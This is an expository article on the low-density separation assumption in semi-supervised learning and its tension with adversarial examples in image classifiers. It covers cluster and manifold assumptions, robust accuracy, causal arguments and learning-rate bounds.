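# The low-density separation assumption in neural classifiers and its link to adversarial examples

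## Classifiers, data density and adversarial examples

The low-density separation assumption, common in machine learning, holds that the boundary between two classes should run through regions of the input space where examples are rare. Researchers have based a family of training methods on it, mostly to make use of unlabelled data. Neural networks that classify images have a well-known defect that seems to conflict with this assumption. For almost every photograph that an ordinary network classifies correctly, some change too small for a person to notice would make the network misclassify it.

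### The classifier and its boundary

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a class. For images, the input is a vector, a list of numbers with one for each pixel and colour channel. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that each belong to one of ten classes, such as cat, dog, airplane or truck. The images are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so each is a vector x of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. Each image can be treated as a single point in a space with 3,072 axes, called the input space.

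A neural classifier passes x through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The last layer gives one score per class, z₁ to z₁₀, and these scores can be of any size and sign. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(c|x) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, call the result the probability vector, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest entry.

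The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so classes that tie in probability also tie in score. The boundary between cat and dog consists of the inputs where z_cat = z_dog and every other score is lower. If the scores are linear in x, this boundary is flat, and its distance from an image of a cat is the gap z_cat − z_dog divided by the rate at which the gap shrinks as the image moves straight towards the boundary. The boundary can therefore be close to an image either because the gap is small or because it shrinks quickly. In a deep network the boundary curves and the formula is only a local approximation, but the same two reasons apply.

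### Input density and unlabelled data

Two probability functions describe a source of data. The input density p(x) measures how likely the source is to produce inputs near x, whatever their class. The conditional probability p(y|x) is the probability of class y given input x. Their product is the joint distribution of inputs and classes, but a classifier models only p(y|x).

The difference matters most for inputs that the source would almost never produce. An image of random coloured dots has a p(x) of practically zero, and asking whether it shows a cat or a truck makes no sense. Softmax still returns ten numbers that sum to one, and ordinary training doesn't force them to be equal. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise images and adjusted the pixels step by step to raise a network's probability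 for a chosen class until it passed 0.9. Some of the images that the network then confidently classified as cats still look like noise to a person. A high p(c|x) is therefore poor evidence that x resembles the data.

A labelled example is a pair (x, y), and an unlabelled example is x alone. Labelling usually takes human time, while images are easy to collect, so a method that could learn from images alone would be valuable. But standard training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise the average of −log p_θ(y|x) over the labelled pairs, which favours a high probability for the correct class. Models of this kind are called discriminative. An unlabelled image has no y to put into the formula, so it doesn't change θ.

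Adding a separate model of the input density, with its own parameters φ, does not help by itself. The log-likelihood of all the data then splits into two sums:

Σ log p_θ(y|x) over the labelled examples + Σ log p_φ(x) over all examples

The unlabelled images appear only in the second sum, which does not contain θ. They therefore improve the estimate of φ but do not change the best θ unless something links θ and φ.

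Suppose that one-dimensional inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the class changes at 0.3. From a million unlabelled inputs, one could learn that the spread is even, but not where the class changes. Now suppose instead that the inputs bunch around 0.1 and 0.8, with almost none in between. If the bunches coincide with the classes, the boundary can be placed in the gap, and one labelled example from each bunch is enough to identify the two sides. However, no number of unlabelled inputs can confirm that the bunches and classes coincide.

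Any method that learns about classes from unlabelled inputs needs an assumption of this sort. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) states a general version, that some of the factors that explain how the inputs vary also explain much of the class, given the input. Low-density separation is more specific, since it assumes that the class boundary lies in sparse regions of p(x).

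### Manifolds, and directions along and away from them

Image data probably have a different shape from bunches on a line. The textbook chapter *Autoencoders* illustrates this shape with a handwritten digit from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images with 784 pixels each. Sliding the digit vertically, a little at a time, produces images that trace a curved path through the 784-dimensional space. A single number, the size of the shift, gives the position on that path. Rotating the digit as well widens the path into a two-dimensional surface, with the shift and the angle as its coordinates. Such a surface is a manifold, a set that may bend through a much larger space but is nearly flat close up and needs only a few coordinates.

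The manifold hypothesis holds that real high-dimensional data, such as images, sounds and text, concentrate near surfaces of much lower dimension. The simplest evidence is that pixels chosen at random almost never form a picture. Bengio and colleagues expect the density to fall off sharply away from the surface, but they do not require the data to lie exactly on it. They also allow for several disconnected manifolds with different dimensions.

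At each point of a manifold in input space, tangent directions run along the surface, and normal directions, which are at right angles to all the tangent ones, lead off it. A tiny shift of the digit, for example, moves the image in a tangent direction, brightening pixels on one edge of each stroke and darkening those on the opposite edge. Small tangent movements should not change the class, since a 3 that moves slightly to the left is still a 3. Faint speckle, in which each pixel changes independently of its neighbours, is almost entirely a movement in normal directions.

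The number of normal directions is the codimension, the dimension of the input space minus that of the manifold. For the digit that slides up and down and rotates, it is 784 − 2 = 782. For real photographs, the manifold's dimension has to be estimated, and Salvatore and colleagues did this in two ways for each class of CIFAR-10. The participation ratio, which measures how many directions account for an appreciable share of the variation among the images, was about 10. A method based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours gave about 20. If 20 is right, the codimension is about 3,050.

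The nearest-neighbour method underestimates dimension unless the sample is enormous, so the true dimension may well be higher. But even a 200-dimensional manifold would leave more than nine tenths of the directions normal to it. The small size of CIFAR-10 images doesn't explain the gap either, because ImageNet photographs are larger, with 150,528 numbers each, and the estimates for their classes were again roughly 20 dimensions.

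### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small perturbation chosen to make the classifier err without changing the input's true class. For an image x with true class c*, a perturbation δ succeeds if its size is at most ε and the class with the highest p(c|x + δ) is no longer c*.

"Size" here means a norm, a rule for measuring the length of a vector. Two norms dominate the literature. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, regardless of how many others change. Machado and colleagues explain that researchers fall back on norms because it is difficult to define a measure of what human vision can detect.

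A norm is a crude substitute for such a measure. Shifting a white digit on a black background by one pixel leaves the digit's identity clear, but it changes some pixels along the edges by nearly the full range from black to white, so the shift is very large in the L-infinity norm. A small perturbation budget therefore guards against changing the true class, but it also excludes many changes that would preserve it.

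Attacks on CIFAR-10 usually limit the perturbation to an L-infinity norm of 8/255. Digital images commonly store each color value as one of 256 levels, so the attacker may change every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. If all 3,072 values change by the full amount, the perturbation's L2 norm is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74.

Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who raises each input by ε where its weight is positive, and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative, raises the score by εmn. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs and the usual perturbation budget, that is about 96m. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically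 move the score by only about 1.7m if the weights all have equal magnitude. This is why a network can be quite steady under random noise but fail under a deliberately chosen perturbation of the same size.

In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. An attacker can use it to find whether slightly increasing each pixel would raise or lower the training loss, which is large when the network is wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step, and called this the fast gradient sign method. On an ImageNet photograph, a perturbation with ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, changed the classification given by GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

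Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported adversarial examples in December 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that the same perturbation can fool a different network trained on a different subset of the data, which rules out the easiest explanation, an accident of one training run. The problem persists in 2026. Salvatore and colleagues judge that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision, and *T-VSS* (2026) describes vision-language models, which handle images together with text, as highly vulnerable too.

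### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every perturbation up to a stated size. Researchers cannot check every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count an input as robust if all of them fail. The resulting estimate can be too high but not too low, because a better attack might succeed where these failed.

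*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard as a common standard for robust models, partly because evaluations often overestimate robustness. The leaderboard scores models with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. It also invites attacks designed for a particular defence, since a model may resist AutoAttack without being robust.

A standard WideResNet-28-10 that Salvatore and colleagues examined had a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 but a robust accuracy of 0% at the usual perturbation budget. The main remedy is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports about 50% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, trained with a fast version of this method.

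*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results from the leaderboard for 98 robust CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024. Their average robust accuracy at 8/255 was 53.44%. The best model reached 75.28%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%, so the attacks still changed its answer from right to wrong on about 18 of every 100 test images. Bunzel also compared 96 of the 98 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on average.

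A robust accuracy of 0% means that every test image the network classifies correctly lies within 8/255 of a decision boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected the opposite for problems with well-separated classes, where a change too small for the image format to record should not change the classifier's answer. Their expectation is reasonable, since changing the pixels in a picture of a cat by 3% does not make it a picture of a truck.

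The separation of the classes is a property of the data source, but the boundary is a property of the trained network, which is fitted only at its training examples. A boundary in a sparse region can also be close to the data. If p(x) drops sharply in some 3,000 normal directions, inputs of very low density begin a short step away from every photograph. Where a learned boundary runs is therefore a separate matter from how far it lies from the data. The puzzle, which concerns both, is why a learned boundary is so close to almost every input if the classes are well separated.

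## What the assumption says and how its versions differ

Classes can be "well separated" because few inputs fall between them or because they are far apart. Most statements of the low-density separation assumption concern only how rare the inputs between classes are, while adversarial examples concern distance. The statements also differ from one another, partly because researchers have used the same names for different ideas.

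### From smoothness to clusters

All the versions build on the smoothness assumption, that inputs close together should have similar outputs. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, the opening chapter of a 2006 book edited by Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, points out that no method could generalise from a finite training set without an assumption of this kind. But smoothness cannot hold everywhere for classes, since two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

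The chapter therefore proposes a version that takes density into account. If two nearby points lie in a high-density region, their outputs should be close, but where data are rare, the output may change abruptly. In dense regions the assumption also applies to distant points, because a chain of nearby points can connect them. For example, two photographs of cats that differ in almost every pixel should share a class if a sequence of common photographs, each close to the next, links them.

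Seeger (2002), in *Learning with labeled and unlabeled data*, describes this idea as the cluster assumption, under which two points should have the same label if some path between them passes only through regions of relatively high p(x). Under this definition, a cluster can be a long, curved band of data and need not be round or compact. The 2006 chapter states more loosely that points in the same cluster are likely to be of the same class.

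Low-density separation restates the idea in terms of the boundary, which should lie where p(x) is small. The phrase appears in the title of Chapelle and Zien's 2005 paper, *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*. The 2006 chapter illustrates it with handwritten zeros and ones. An image exactly on the boundary between them would probably look like a very elongated zero, which people seldom write.

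Researchers differ on how low-density separation relates to the cluster assumption. The chapter treats the two as equivalent. *Improved Generalization in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Mey and Loog, 2022) calls low-density separation a specific instance of the cluster assumption. *Beyond the Low-density Separation Principle* (Sakai, du Plessis and colleagues, 2016) uses low-density separation as the general term, with the cluster and manifold assumptions as examples.

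### Versions for data on manifolds

Mey and Loog point out that the term "manifold assumption" is ambiguous. Some authors mean only the manifold hypothesis, which doesn't restrict how the classes are arranged on the surface. Others mean that points close together along the surface have similar class probabilities. Mey and Loog regard this second meaning as the cluster assumption with closeness measured along the surface.

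*The Manifold Tangent Classifier* (Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues, 2011) avoided the ambiguity by listing three hypotheses under separate names. One is that p(x) has something in common with p(y|x), and another is the ordinary manifold hypothesis. Only the third, the "manifold hypothesis for classification", assumes that different classes concentrate along different manifolds with regions of low density between them.

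Bengio and colleagues included natural clustering in their 2012 list of general assumptions about the world. It is nearly the same as the low-density separation assumption. Under natural clustering, different classes occupy separate manifolds, and small movements along a manifold tend to preserve the class. Bengio and colleagues add that a straight line between examples of different classes generally passes through a region of low density.

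Moving along a straight line between two images means blending them pixel by pixel. The midpoint is something like a double exposure, which an ordinary collection of photographs would hardly ever contain, whether the two images show a cat and a truck or two different cats. A low-density region on the line between two examples is therefore poor evidence that their classes differ.

The statement about straight lines is also weaker than low-density separation. If the whole boundary is sparse, every straight line between the classes meets a sparse point, because it has to cross the boundary. But almost every such line can cross a sparse region even when parts of the boundary are dense. Suppose the data lie evenly around a thin ring, with one class on the left half and the other on the right. Almost every straight line from one class to the other crosses the empty middle, yet the boundary still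 has to cut the ring at the top and bottom, where data are as common as anywhere else on it.

### A formal version with density level sets

None of these statements gives a threshold for high density. Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption*, dates Seeger's proposal to 2000 and identifies two obstacles to using it in a proof. "Relatively high" density is not defined, and "should have the same label" makes no sense if the label is partly random even when the input is known.

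Rigollet's formal version covers two classes, 0 and 1. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x belongs to class 1. The best possible classifier answers 1 wherever η(x) ≥ 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. For a threshold λ > 0, the level set of the density is

Γ(λ) = {x : p(x) ≥ λ}

Γ(λ) is the set of points where the density p(x) is above λ, and the clusters are its connected pieces. The cluster assumption is then that the best possible classifier gives a single answer throughout each cluster.

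This is a fairly mild condition on the labels. A cluster may contain many members of both classes, as long as the same class is more probable at every point. For example, a cluster where η(x) is 0.51 everywhere meets the condition, even though almost half its inputs belong to class 0.

Rigollet excludes sets with infinitely thin parts, because such a part could connect two regions without containing any data. He also introduces a scale, s₀, because regions separated by a tiny gap should arguably count as one. Two points belong to the same cluster if a sequence of points in Γ(λ) connects them with no step longer than s₀. A gap therefore separates two clusters only if it is wider than s₀.

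The user has to choose both λ and s₀. Lowering λ enlarges the islands and eventually joins them, which makes the assumption more demanding. Rigollet suggests treating λ as a measure of how much the user trusts the assumption. If λ is above the highest peak, there are no islands and the assumption is true of any data. The user could choose with the help of labelled examples, for instance by lowering λ until the clusters become too mixed, but the method is meant for problems where labels are scarce.

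Sometimes no single λ works, either. Suppose two neighbouring clusters, one for each class, both peak at a density of 1.0, with a valley of 0.3 between them, and a third cluster elsewhere peaks at only 0.2. A λ above 0.3 separates the neighbours but misses the third cluster, while a λ below 0.2 includes the third cluster but joins the neighbours. Rigollet acknowledges this as a major drawback of his definition, since many real data sets have clusters that appear only at different density levels.

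The formal assumption does not restrict the classes outside the clusters, so it does not determine where in a gap between clusters the boundary should run. Rigollet proves that unlabelled data cannot speed up learning outside the clusters, and the fast learning rates he derives apply only inside them.

### How far the cluster and low-density versions are equivalent

*Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* argues for equivalence by showing that a boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster into two classes. Conversely, if a cluster contains many members of two classes, a boundary has to run through it.

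Level sets make it possible to check this. Suppose that the density is continuous, that clusters are the connected pieces of Γ(λ), and that a point x is sparse if p(x) is below the same λ. If the best classifier's boundary stays in sparse places, it never enters a cluster, so the classifier's answer is constant on each cluster. Conversely, suppose the answer is constant on each cluster. Any point with a density above λ has a small neighbourhood inside one cluster, where the answer does not change, so the point is not on the boundary. The two versions agree except where the boundary's density is exactly λ.

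This agreement depends on the definition of a cluster, and it can fail if the definition requires a minimum gap, s₀, between clusters. For example, suppose s₀ is 1 and two dense regions, each containing one class, are 0.5 apart with nothing between them. The boundary can run through the empty gap, so low-density separation holds. But Rigollet's definition merges the regions into one cluster that contains two classes, so his cluster assumption fails. Clustering algorithms that fit a fixed number of round groups can also join inputs across a gap. Mey and Loog's description of low-density separation as one instance of the cluster assumption is therefore safer.

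Both versions allow gaps within a class. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (Carbonnelle, 2022) argues that standard image collections contain many more clusters than classes. It cites CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 in which 20 broad classes divide into 100 narrower ones. The flower class, for example, consists of orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. If each kind of flower forms its own cluster, the boundary around the flower class must follow the gaps between flowers and other classes, but not the gaps between kinds of flower.

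Density alone does not determine which gaps the class boundary should follow. With ten clusters and two classes, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to give each cluster a class, and all of them satisfy both versions of the assumption. Two of these put every cluster in the same class, so no boundary separates any of the data. Choosing among them requires labels, and without further assumptions each cluster needs at least one. Carbonnelle adds that natural clustering, in its general form, does not specify the clusters' shapes, their relative densities or the distances between them.

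### Two overlapping Gaussians

The density of inputs at a boundary depends on how much the classes overlap, and it is easy to calculate in a one-dimensional example. Half the inputs belong to class 0 and follow a normal distribution with mean −a and variance 1. The other half belong to class 1 and follow a normal distribution with mean a and the same variance. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* says that semi-supervised learning properly started with research in the 1970s on models of this kind, which have one Gaussian for each class and equal covariances.

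With φ for the standard normal density, the input density is

p(x) = ½φ(x + a) + ½φ(x − a)

The probability of class 1 given x works out as η(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2ax)), which is exactly 1/2 at x = 0. The best boundary is therefore at 0, whatever the value of a. The density there is φ(a), and the density at either class mean is ½(φ(0) + φ(2a)), so the ratio between them is

p(0)/p(a) = 2exp(−a²/2) / (1 + exp(−2a²))

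The lowest possible error is the share of each class that falls on the wrong side of 0.

| a | Density at the best boundary, relative to a class mean | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.13% |

At a = 1 the two humps merge into one, and the best boundary sits at the peak of the density. Low-density separation is false for these data, even though the best classifier is right 84% of the time. A learner that only moved its boundary towards sparser inputs would move it into one of the tails, put nearly every input in the same class, and be wrong about half the time.

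At a = 2 the density is about 0.054 at the boundary and 0.2 at the class means. For any λ between these values, Γ(λ) consists of two intervals, one on each side of 0, and Rigollet's version of the assumption holds. For a lower λ the intervals join and the assumption fails. At a = 3 the range of suitable thresholds extends down to about 0.0044, while at a = 1 the assumption fails for every λ below the peak. So except in extreme cases, data satisfy the assumption to a degree, and a yes-or-no answer depends on the threshold.

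### Separation in density and in distance

Distance separation, a different condition, holds if every input the source can produce from one class is at least 2r from every input it can produce from another. A boundary midway between the classes would then be at least r from all of these inputs, so no perturbation smaller than r could take one across it. The value of r depends on the norm and on the units of the inputs.

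Low density at the boundary does not guarantee any minimum distance between the classes. If class 0 is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and class 1 between 1.001 and 2, the gap between them is empty, but r is only 0.0005. For the Gaussians, r is zero even at a = 3, because a normal distribution has no edge, so inputs of the two classes can be arbitrarily close. Dividing every input by 1,000 would shrink every distance by the same factor but leave the density ratios in the table unchanged.

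Distance separation, by contrast, implies an empty gap if it holds for everything the source can produce. But researchers can measure distances only between the examples they have, and those distances can be large even when the source leaves no gap.

Sampled images from opposite classes can be far apart even when the density at the class boundary is not low. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 numbers were an independent random value, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class depended only on whether the first number exceeded 0.5. The density at the boundary would be the same as everywhere else in the cube of possible images. The squared difference between two of these values averages 1/6, so two images would typically be √(3072/6), or about 22.6, apart in the L2 norm. In a sample of 50,000 images, even the closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 20 apart.

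The true boundary in this example is also close to every image, since changing the first number by 0.5 is always enough to reach it. A large distance between sampled examples means only that some boundary could stay far from all of them. The true boundary or a trained network's boundary could still be close to the data.

### Classes that meet where data are common

The random images are artificial, but many real labels come from a cut-off on a continuous quantity. Suppose someone sorts photographs of people into "under 40" and "40 or over". Photographs of people aged 39 and 41 are probably about equally common, so there is no reason to expect a gap at 40. Dividing patients at a certain blood pressure, or borrowers at a certain income, creates the same situation.

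Such classes can be perfectly predictable. If the input includes the person's exact age, the lowest possible error is zero, compared with 15.9% for the Gaussians with a = 1, yet both boundaries run through dense regions. Bengio and colleagues describe the class distributions under natural clustering as well separated and not overlapping much. These are different properties, since the two age groups touch without overlapping.

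Two classes can also lie on one connected manifold. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, and the angles in between form a continuous path between the two digits. If the data source rotated every digit by a random angle, all positions along this path would be about equally common, and any boundary between 6 and 9 would have to cross the path where data are dense. In ordinary handwriting, people rarely write a 6 on its side, so the middle of the path is sparse. The manifold is the same in both cases, and only the frequency of inputs along it differs.

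The turning digit also exposes a weakness in the argument from chains of nearby points. A one-degree turn almost never changes the class, but 180 of them do. If each step independently had a 99% chance of preserving the class, the chance that all 180 would preserve it is only about 16%. The two ends of a long path are therefore much less likely to share a class than neighbours on it.

Seeger wrote that the cluster assumption usually fails somewhere in the region of interest, and that a few labels may give reason to split a cluster even though no sparse region crosses it. For most assumptions of this kind, Mey and Loog consider it unclear whether anyone can effectively verify them or has to know in advance that they hold.

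### Three claims about the boundary

The usual wording, that the boundary should lie in a low-density region, does not specify whose boundary it is. It could be the place where the true classes change, or the place where a trained classifier changes its answer. Distance often enters as well. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* describes methods that implement low-density separation by pushing the boundary away from unlabelled points, which is a different aim from moving it to where p(x) is small. That makes three separate claims:

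- **(A)** The true classes change where p(x) is small.
- **(B)** The learned boundary lies where p(x) is small.
- **(C)** The learned boundary is far from the data.

Claim A is about the data source, so no training method can make it true. The cluster assumption, the manifold hypothesis for classification and natural clustering are versions of Claim A. Claims B and C are about a particular trained network, so training can affect whether they hold.

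Neither A nor B implies the other. With the Gaussians at a = 3, A holds because the true classes change in a sparse region, but a learner with few or misleading labels might violate B by putting its boundary at 2.5, in the middle of class 1. At a = 1, A fails, but a learner could still satisfy B by putting its boundary far out in a tail, where data are sparse and the true classes do not change.

B does not imply C either, because a boundary inside an empty gap of width 0.001 is always within 0.001 of a possible input. C would imply B if it held for every input the source can produce. If C holds only for most of the data, the boundary can still cut through one small, dense cluster.

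## Why class boundaries are expected where data are sparse

Any argument for claim A has to be based on how classes and inputs arise. One such argument is based on how people name things, and another on whether the class causes the input. Most of the many theorems on how much unlabelled data can help a learner take some version of the assumption as a premise, so they show how useful it would be if true, but not whether it is true.

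### Categories that people name

Bengio and colleagues say that natural clustering is consistent with the idea that people named categories because the world already contains these groups. On this view, brains discover the groups and cultures pass on their names. Machine learning tasks often involve predicting those names.

The argument first assumes that things in the world fall into clusters with little between them. Animals fit this assumption, since almost nothing lies between cats and dogs, but people also name parts of continuous ranges such as colour, age and income.

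Low-density separation also requires people to draw class distinctions where data are sparse, but they often draw them for other reasons. A gardener calls a plant a weed because she doesn't want it there, and a weed may look more like the crop beside it than like other weeds.

Many tasks define their classes by cut-offs instead of everyday names. A bank may base its cut-off for loans on the cost of defaults, and a legislature may base an age of majority on convention. Neither has any reason to set the cut-off at a value that few people have.

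Even categories that are clearly separated in everyday experience may have no gap between them in a data set. People learn to tell cats from dogs by watching them move and seeing them from many sides. Low-density separation concerns pixel vectors, however, and a small animal photographed from behind in poor light could be either. The naming argument therefore supports claim A for common kinds of object, but hardly at all for labels defined by a cut-off.

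### Whether the class causes the input

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, asked when p(x) can contain any information about p(y|x). Their model has one cause C and one effect E. A mechanism φ produces the effect from the cause and some random noise N:

E = φ(C, N)

The noise is independent of the cause, and no hidden third factor influences both. The crucial premise is that the mechanism and the distribution of the cause contain no information about each other. For example, if some causes become more common, we have no reason to expect a change in how causes produce effects.

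If the input is the cause and the class is the effect, p(y|x) is the mechanism, and by this premise p(x) contains no information about it. One example is splicing, in which a cell cuts pieces out of the RNA copy of a gene and joins the rest. The genetic sequence influences where the cuts fall. Species have different sequences but plausibly share the same basic machinery, and collecting more sequences would not reveal how it works. Unlabelled inputs could still help in a more limited way. Mey and Loog point out that even in this case, a classifier's average error depends on which inputs are common.

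Handwritten digits have the opposite causal direction. A person's intention to write a 7 causes a movement of the hand, which produces the image, so the class causes the input. The mechanism is now p(x|y), and

p(x) = Σ p(y) p(x|y), summed over the classes

p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y) / p(x)

The same two parts, p(y) and p(x|y), appear in both expressions, so learning about p(x) can narrow down p(y|x).

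The independence premise is plausible for a process like splicing, but less so where people decide on the classes. Suppose a teacher sets the pass mark in the widest gap between exam scores. The score causes the grade, but the rule depends on how the scores are spread, so someone who saw only the scores could guess the pass mark. The naming argument is essentially that people do something similar with words.

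The causal direction can also be unclear. The animal in front of the camera causes the photograph, but a person labels the photograph by looking at it, so the photograph causes the label. If the photograph is taken as the cause of the label, the causal argument alone gives no reason to expect unlabelled photographs to be informative.

Schölkopf and colleagues checked their prediction against published results. They sorted data sets by hand into causal ones, where the inputs mainly cause the target, and those where at least one input is an effect of the target or shares a hidden cause with it. They could not place some of the 26 classification data sets. On these 26 they looked at self-training, in which a classifier labels the unlabelled inputs and then trains on them. Self-training did not significantly reduce the error on the three causal data sets, but it helped on several of the others.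 For continuous targets, a different method improved predictions on all seven data sets where the target causes some of the inputs (p = 0.016), but brought no significant improvement on nine causal ones (p = 0.65).

This evidence is modest. With seven data sets, 0.016 is the lowest p-value the test can produce, and three causal data sets are too few to rule out a benefit. Schölkopf and colleagues describe their sorting as subjective and their analysis as preliminary.

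Many prediction problems use both causes and effects as inputs. A doctor may predict a disease from risk factors, which are possible causes, and from symptoms, which are effects. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) argue in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* that, for such problems, the useful information in unlabelled data lies in how the effects vary for given causes, and that the overall density can mislead. In one of their illustrations, the inputs form two groups according to the sign of a causal feature, but each class runs through both groups along its own line. A method that placed its boundary where data are sparse would separate the groups instead of the classes and be wrong about half the time.

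Claim A can fail even when every input is an effect of the class. A source that first draws the class and then the input can produce the overlapping Gaussians with a = 1, where the best boundary is at the peak of the density. The causal argument shows when unlabelled data could be informative, but low-density separation is only one form that the information could take. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) mentions another, the condition behind a method called co-training, which is that different inputs are independent of one another once the class is known, as expected if the class is their only cause.

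### How overlap reduces the value of unlabelled data

If the class causes the input, p(x) is a mixture with one distribution per class. *Finite sample analysis of semi-supervised learning* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) traces a statistical argument about such mixtures to Castelli and Cover. If only one set of class distributions could have produced the mixture, enough unlabelled data would reveal those distributions, and labels would be needed only to match each one to its class.

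Mey and Loog give the learning rate for this setting with two classes, whose densities can be written f₀ and f₁. The excess error is the error beyond that of the best possible classifier. With equally common classes, unlimited unlabelled data and n labels, it is at most roughly

(∫ √(f₀(x) f₁(x)) dx)ⁿ

The integral measures how much the classes overlap, from 0 if they never produce the same inputs to 1 if their distributions are identical. For the Gaussians with means −a and a, it equals exp(−a²/2).

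Overlap also makes the unlabelled examples less informative. Suppose the Gaussians are in a space with several dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction and means at −μ and μ, each a distance a from the origin. The best boundary passes through the origin at right angles to μ, so the learner needs to find the direction of μ. Fisher information measures how precisely an unknown quantity can be estimated from an example. For this direction, in suitable units, a labelled example has a Fisher information of 1, and an unlabelled example has the average of (2η(x) − 1)². That expression is 1 when the class of an input is certain and 0 when both classes are equally likely.

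| a | Value of an unlabelled example for finding the boundary's direction, in labelled examples | Factor by which each label multiplies the bound on excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.011 |

At a = 1, an unlabelled example is still worth more than half as much as a labelled one, even though the boundary runs through the peak of the density. The learner doesn't need a gap because this calculation gives it the Gaussian form of each class. Assuming a gap where none exists can do harm. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite a result by Ben-David, Lu and Pál that the cluster assumption can reduce accuracy even when the data come from two single-peaked Gaussians.

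In this family of examples, unlabelled data become more useful as data near the class boundary become sparser. But nobody knows the shape of the class distributions for photographs, so a learner needs an assumption that does not depend on that shape.

### Fast rates when each cluster has one majority class

Rigollet uses his formal cluster assumption instead, under which the best classifier gives a single answer throughout each cluster. A learner that knows the clusters can take a majority vote among the labelled examples in each. The vote goes wrong only if the minority class happens to do at least as well in the sample, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of labels. Let δ_j be the share of all inputs that fall in cluster j, multiplied by the average of |2η(x) − 1| there. Rigollet proves that

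excess error on the clusters ≤ 2 Σ δ_j exp(−n δ_j² / 2)

If two clusters each contain half the data, and η(x) is 0.9 throughout one and 0.1 throughout the other, then each δ is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The bound is 2.9% with 50 labels and 0.05% with 100. Without such an assumption, excess error typically falls as 1/√n, so doubling the labels would cut it by only about 30%.

In practice, a learner must estimate the clusters from m unlabelled inputs. This adds an error term that shrinks only as a power of m, so m must grow exponentially with n to keep the fast rate. Mey and Loog add that the fast rate is not a worst-case guarantee. If an adversary could choose a harder problem for each n, with δ = 1/√n, the exponent would stay at −1/2 and the bound would fall only as 1/√n.

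The theorem assumes a version of claim A, so it shows why the assumption would be valuable but is no evidence that the assumption holds.

### Gaps and sample size

With enough labelled examples, a supervised learner can also find the gaps between clusters, without any unlabelled data. Singh and colleagues worked out when unlabelled examples help. In their model, inputs lie in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and come from several clusters with sharp edges. The narrowest gap or cluster has width γ. Neighbouring examples in a sample of n are typically about n^(−1/d) apart, and a learner can detect a gap from the sample only if it is wide compared with this spacing.

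Unlabelled data improve the rate only when γ is smaller than the spacing of the labelled examples but larger than the spacing of the unlabelled ones. Above that range a supervised learner finds the clusters without unlabelled data, and below it no learner finds them.

This range depends on the dimension. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the spacing in two dimensions is 0.1 for 100 labelled examples and 0.001 for a million unlabelled ones, so the useful gaps span a factor of 100. In 20 dimensions, the spacings are 0.79 and 0.50, so the useful gaps span a factor of only 1.6. Salvatore and colleagues estimated a dimension of roughly 20 for a single class of CIFAR-10, though Singh and colleagues only conjecture that a similar analysis applies to manifolds.

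Within the useful range, unlabelled data can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. For classification, about log n labels can give the accuracy that would otherwise require n. For continuous targets, Singh and colleagues compare error rates that depend on d and on the smoothness of the target function. With d = 4 and a smoothness of 2 (roughly, two derivatives), a supervised learner's squared error cannot fall faster than n^(−1/4), while a semi-supervised learner, which also uses unlabelled data, achieves about n^(−1/2). At these rates, halving the error takes 16 times as many labels with supervised learning but only 4 times as many with semi-supervised learning. However, the comparison assumes far more than n^(2d) unlabelled examples, which for 100 labels means far more than 10¹⁶.

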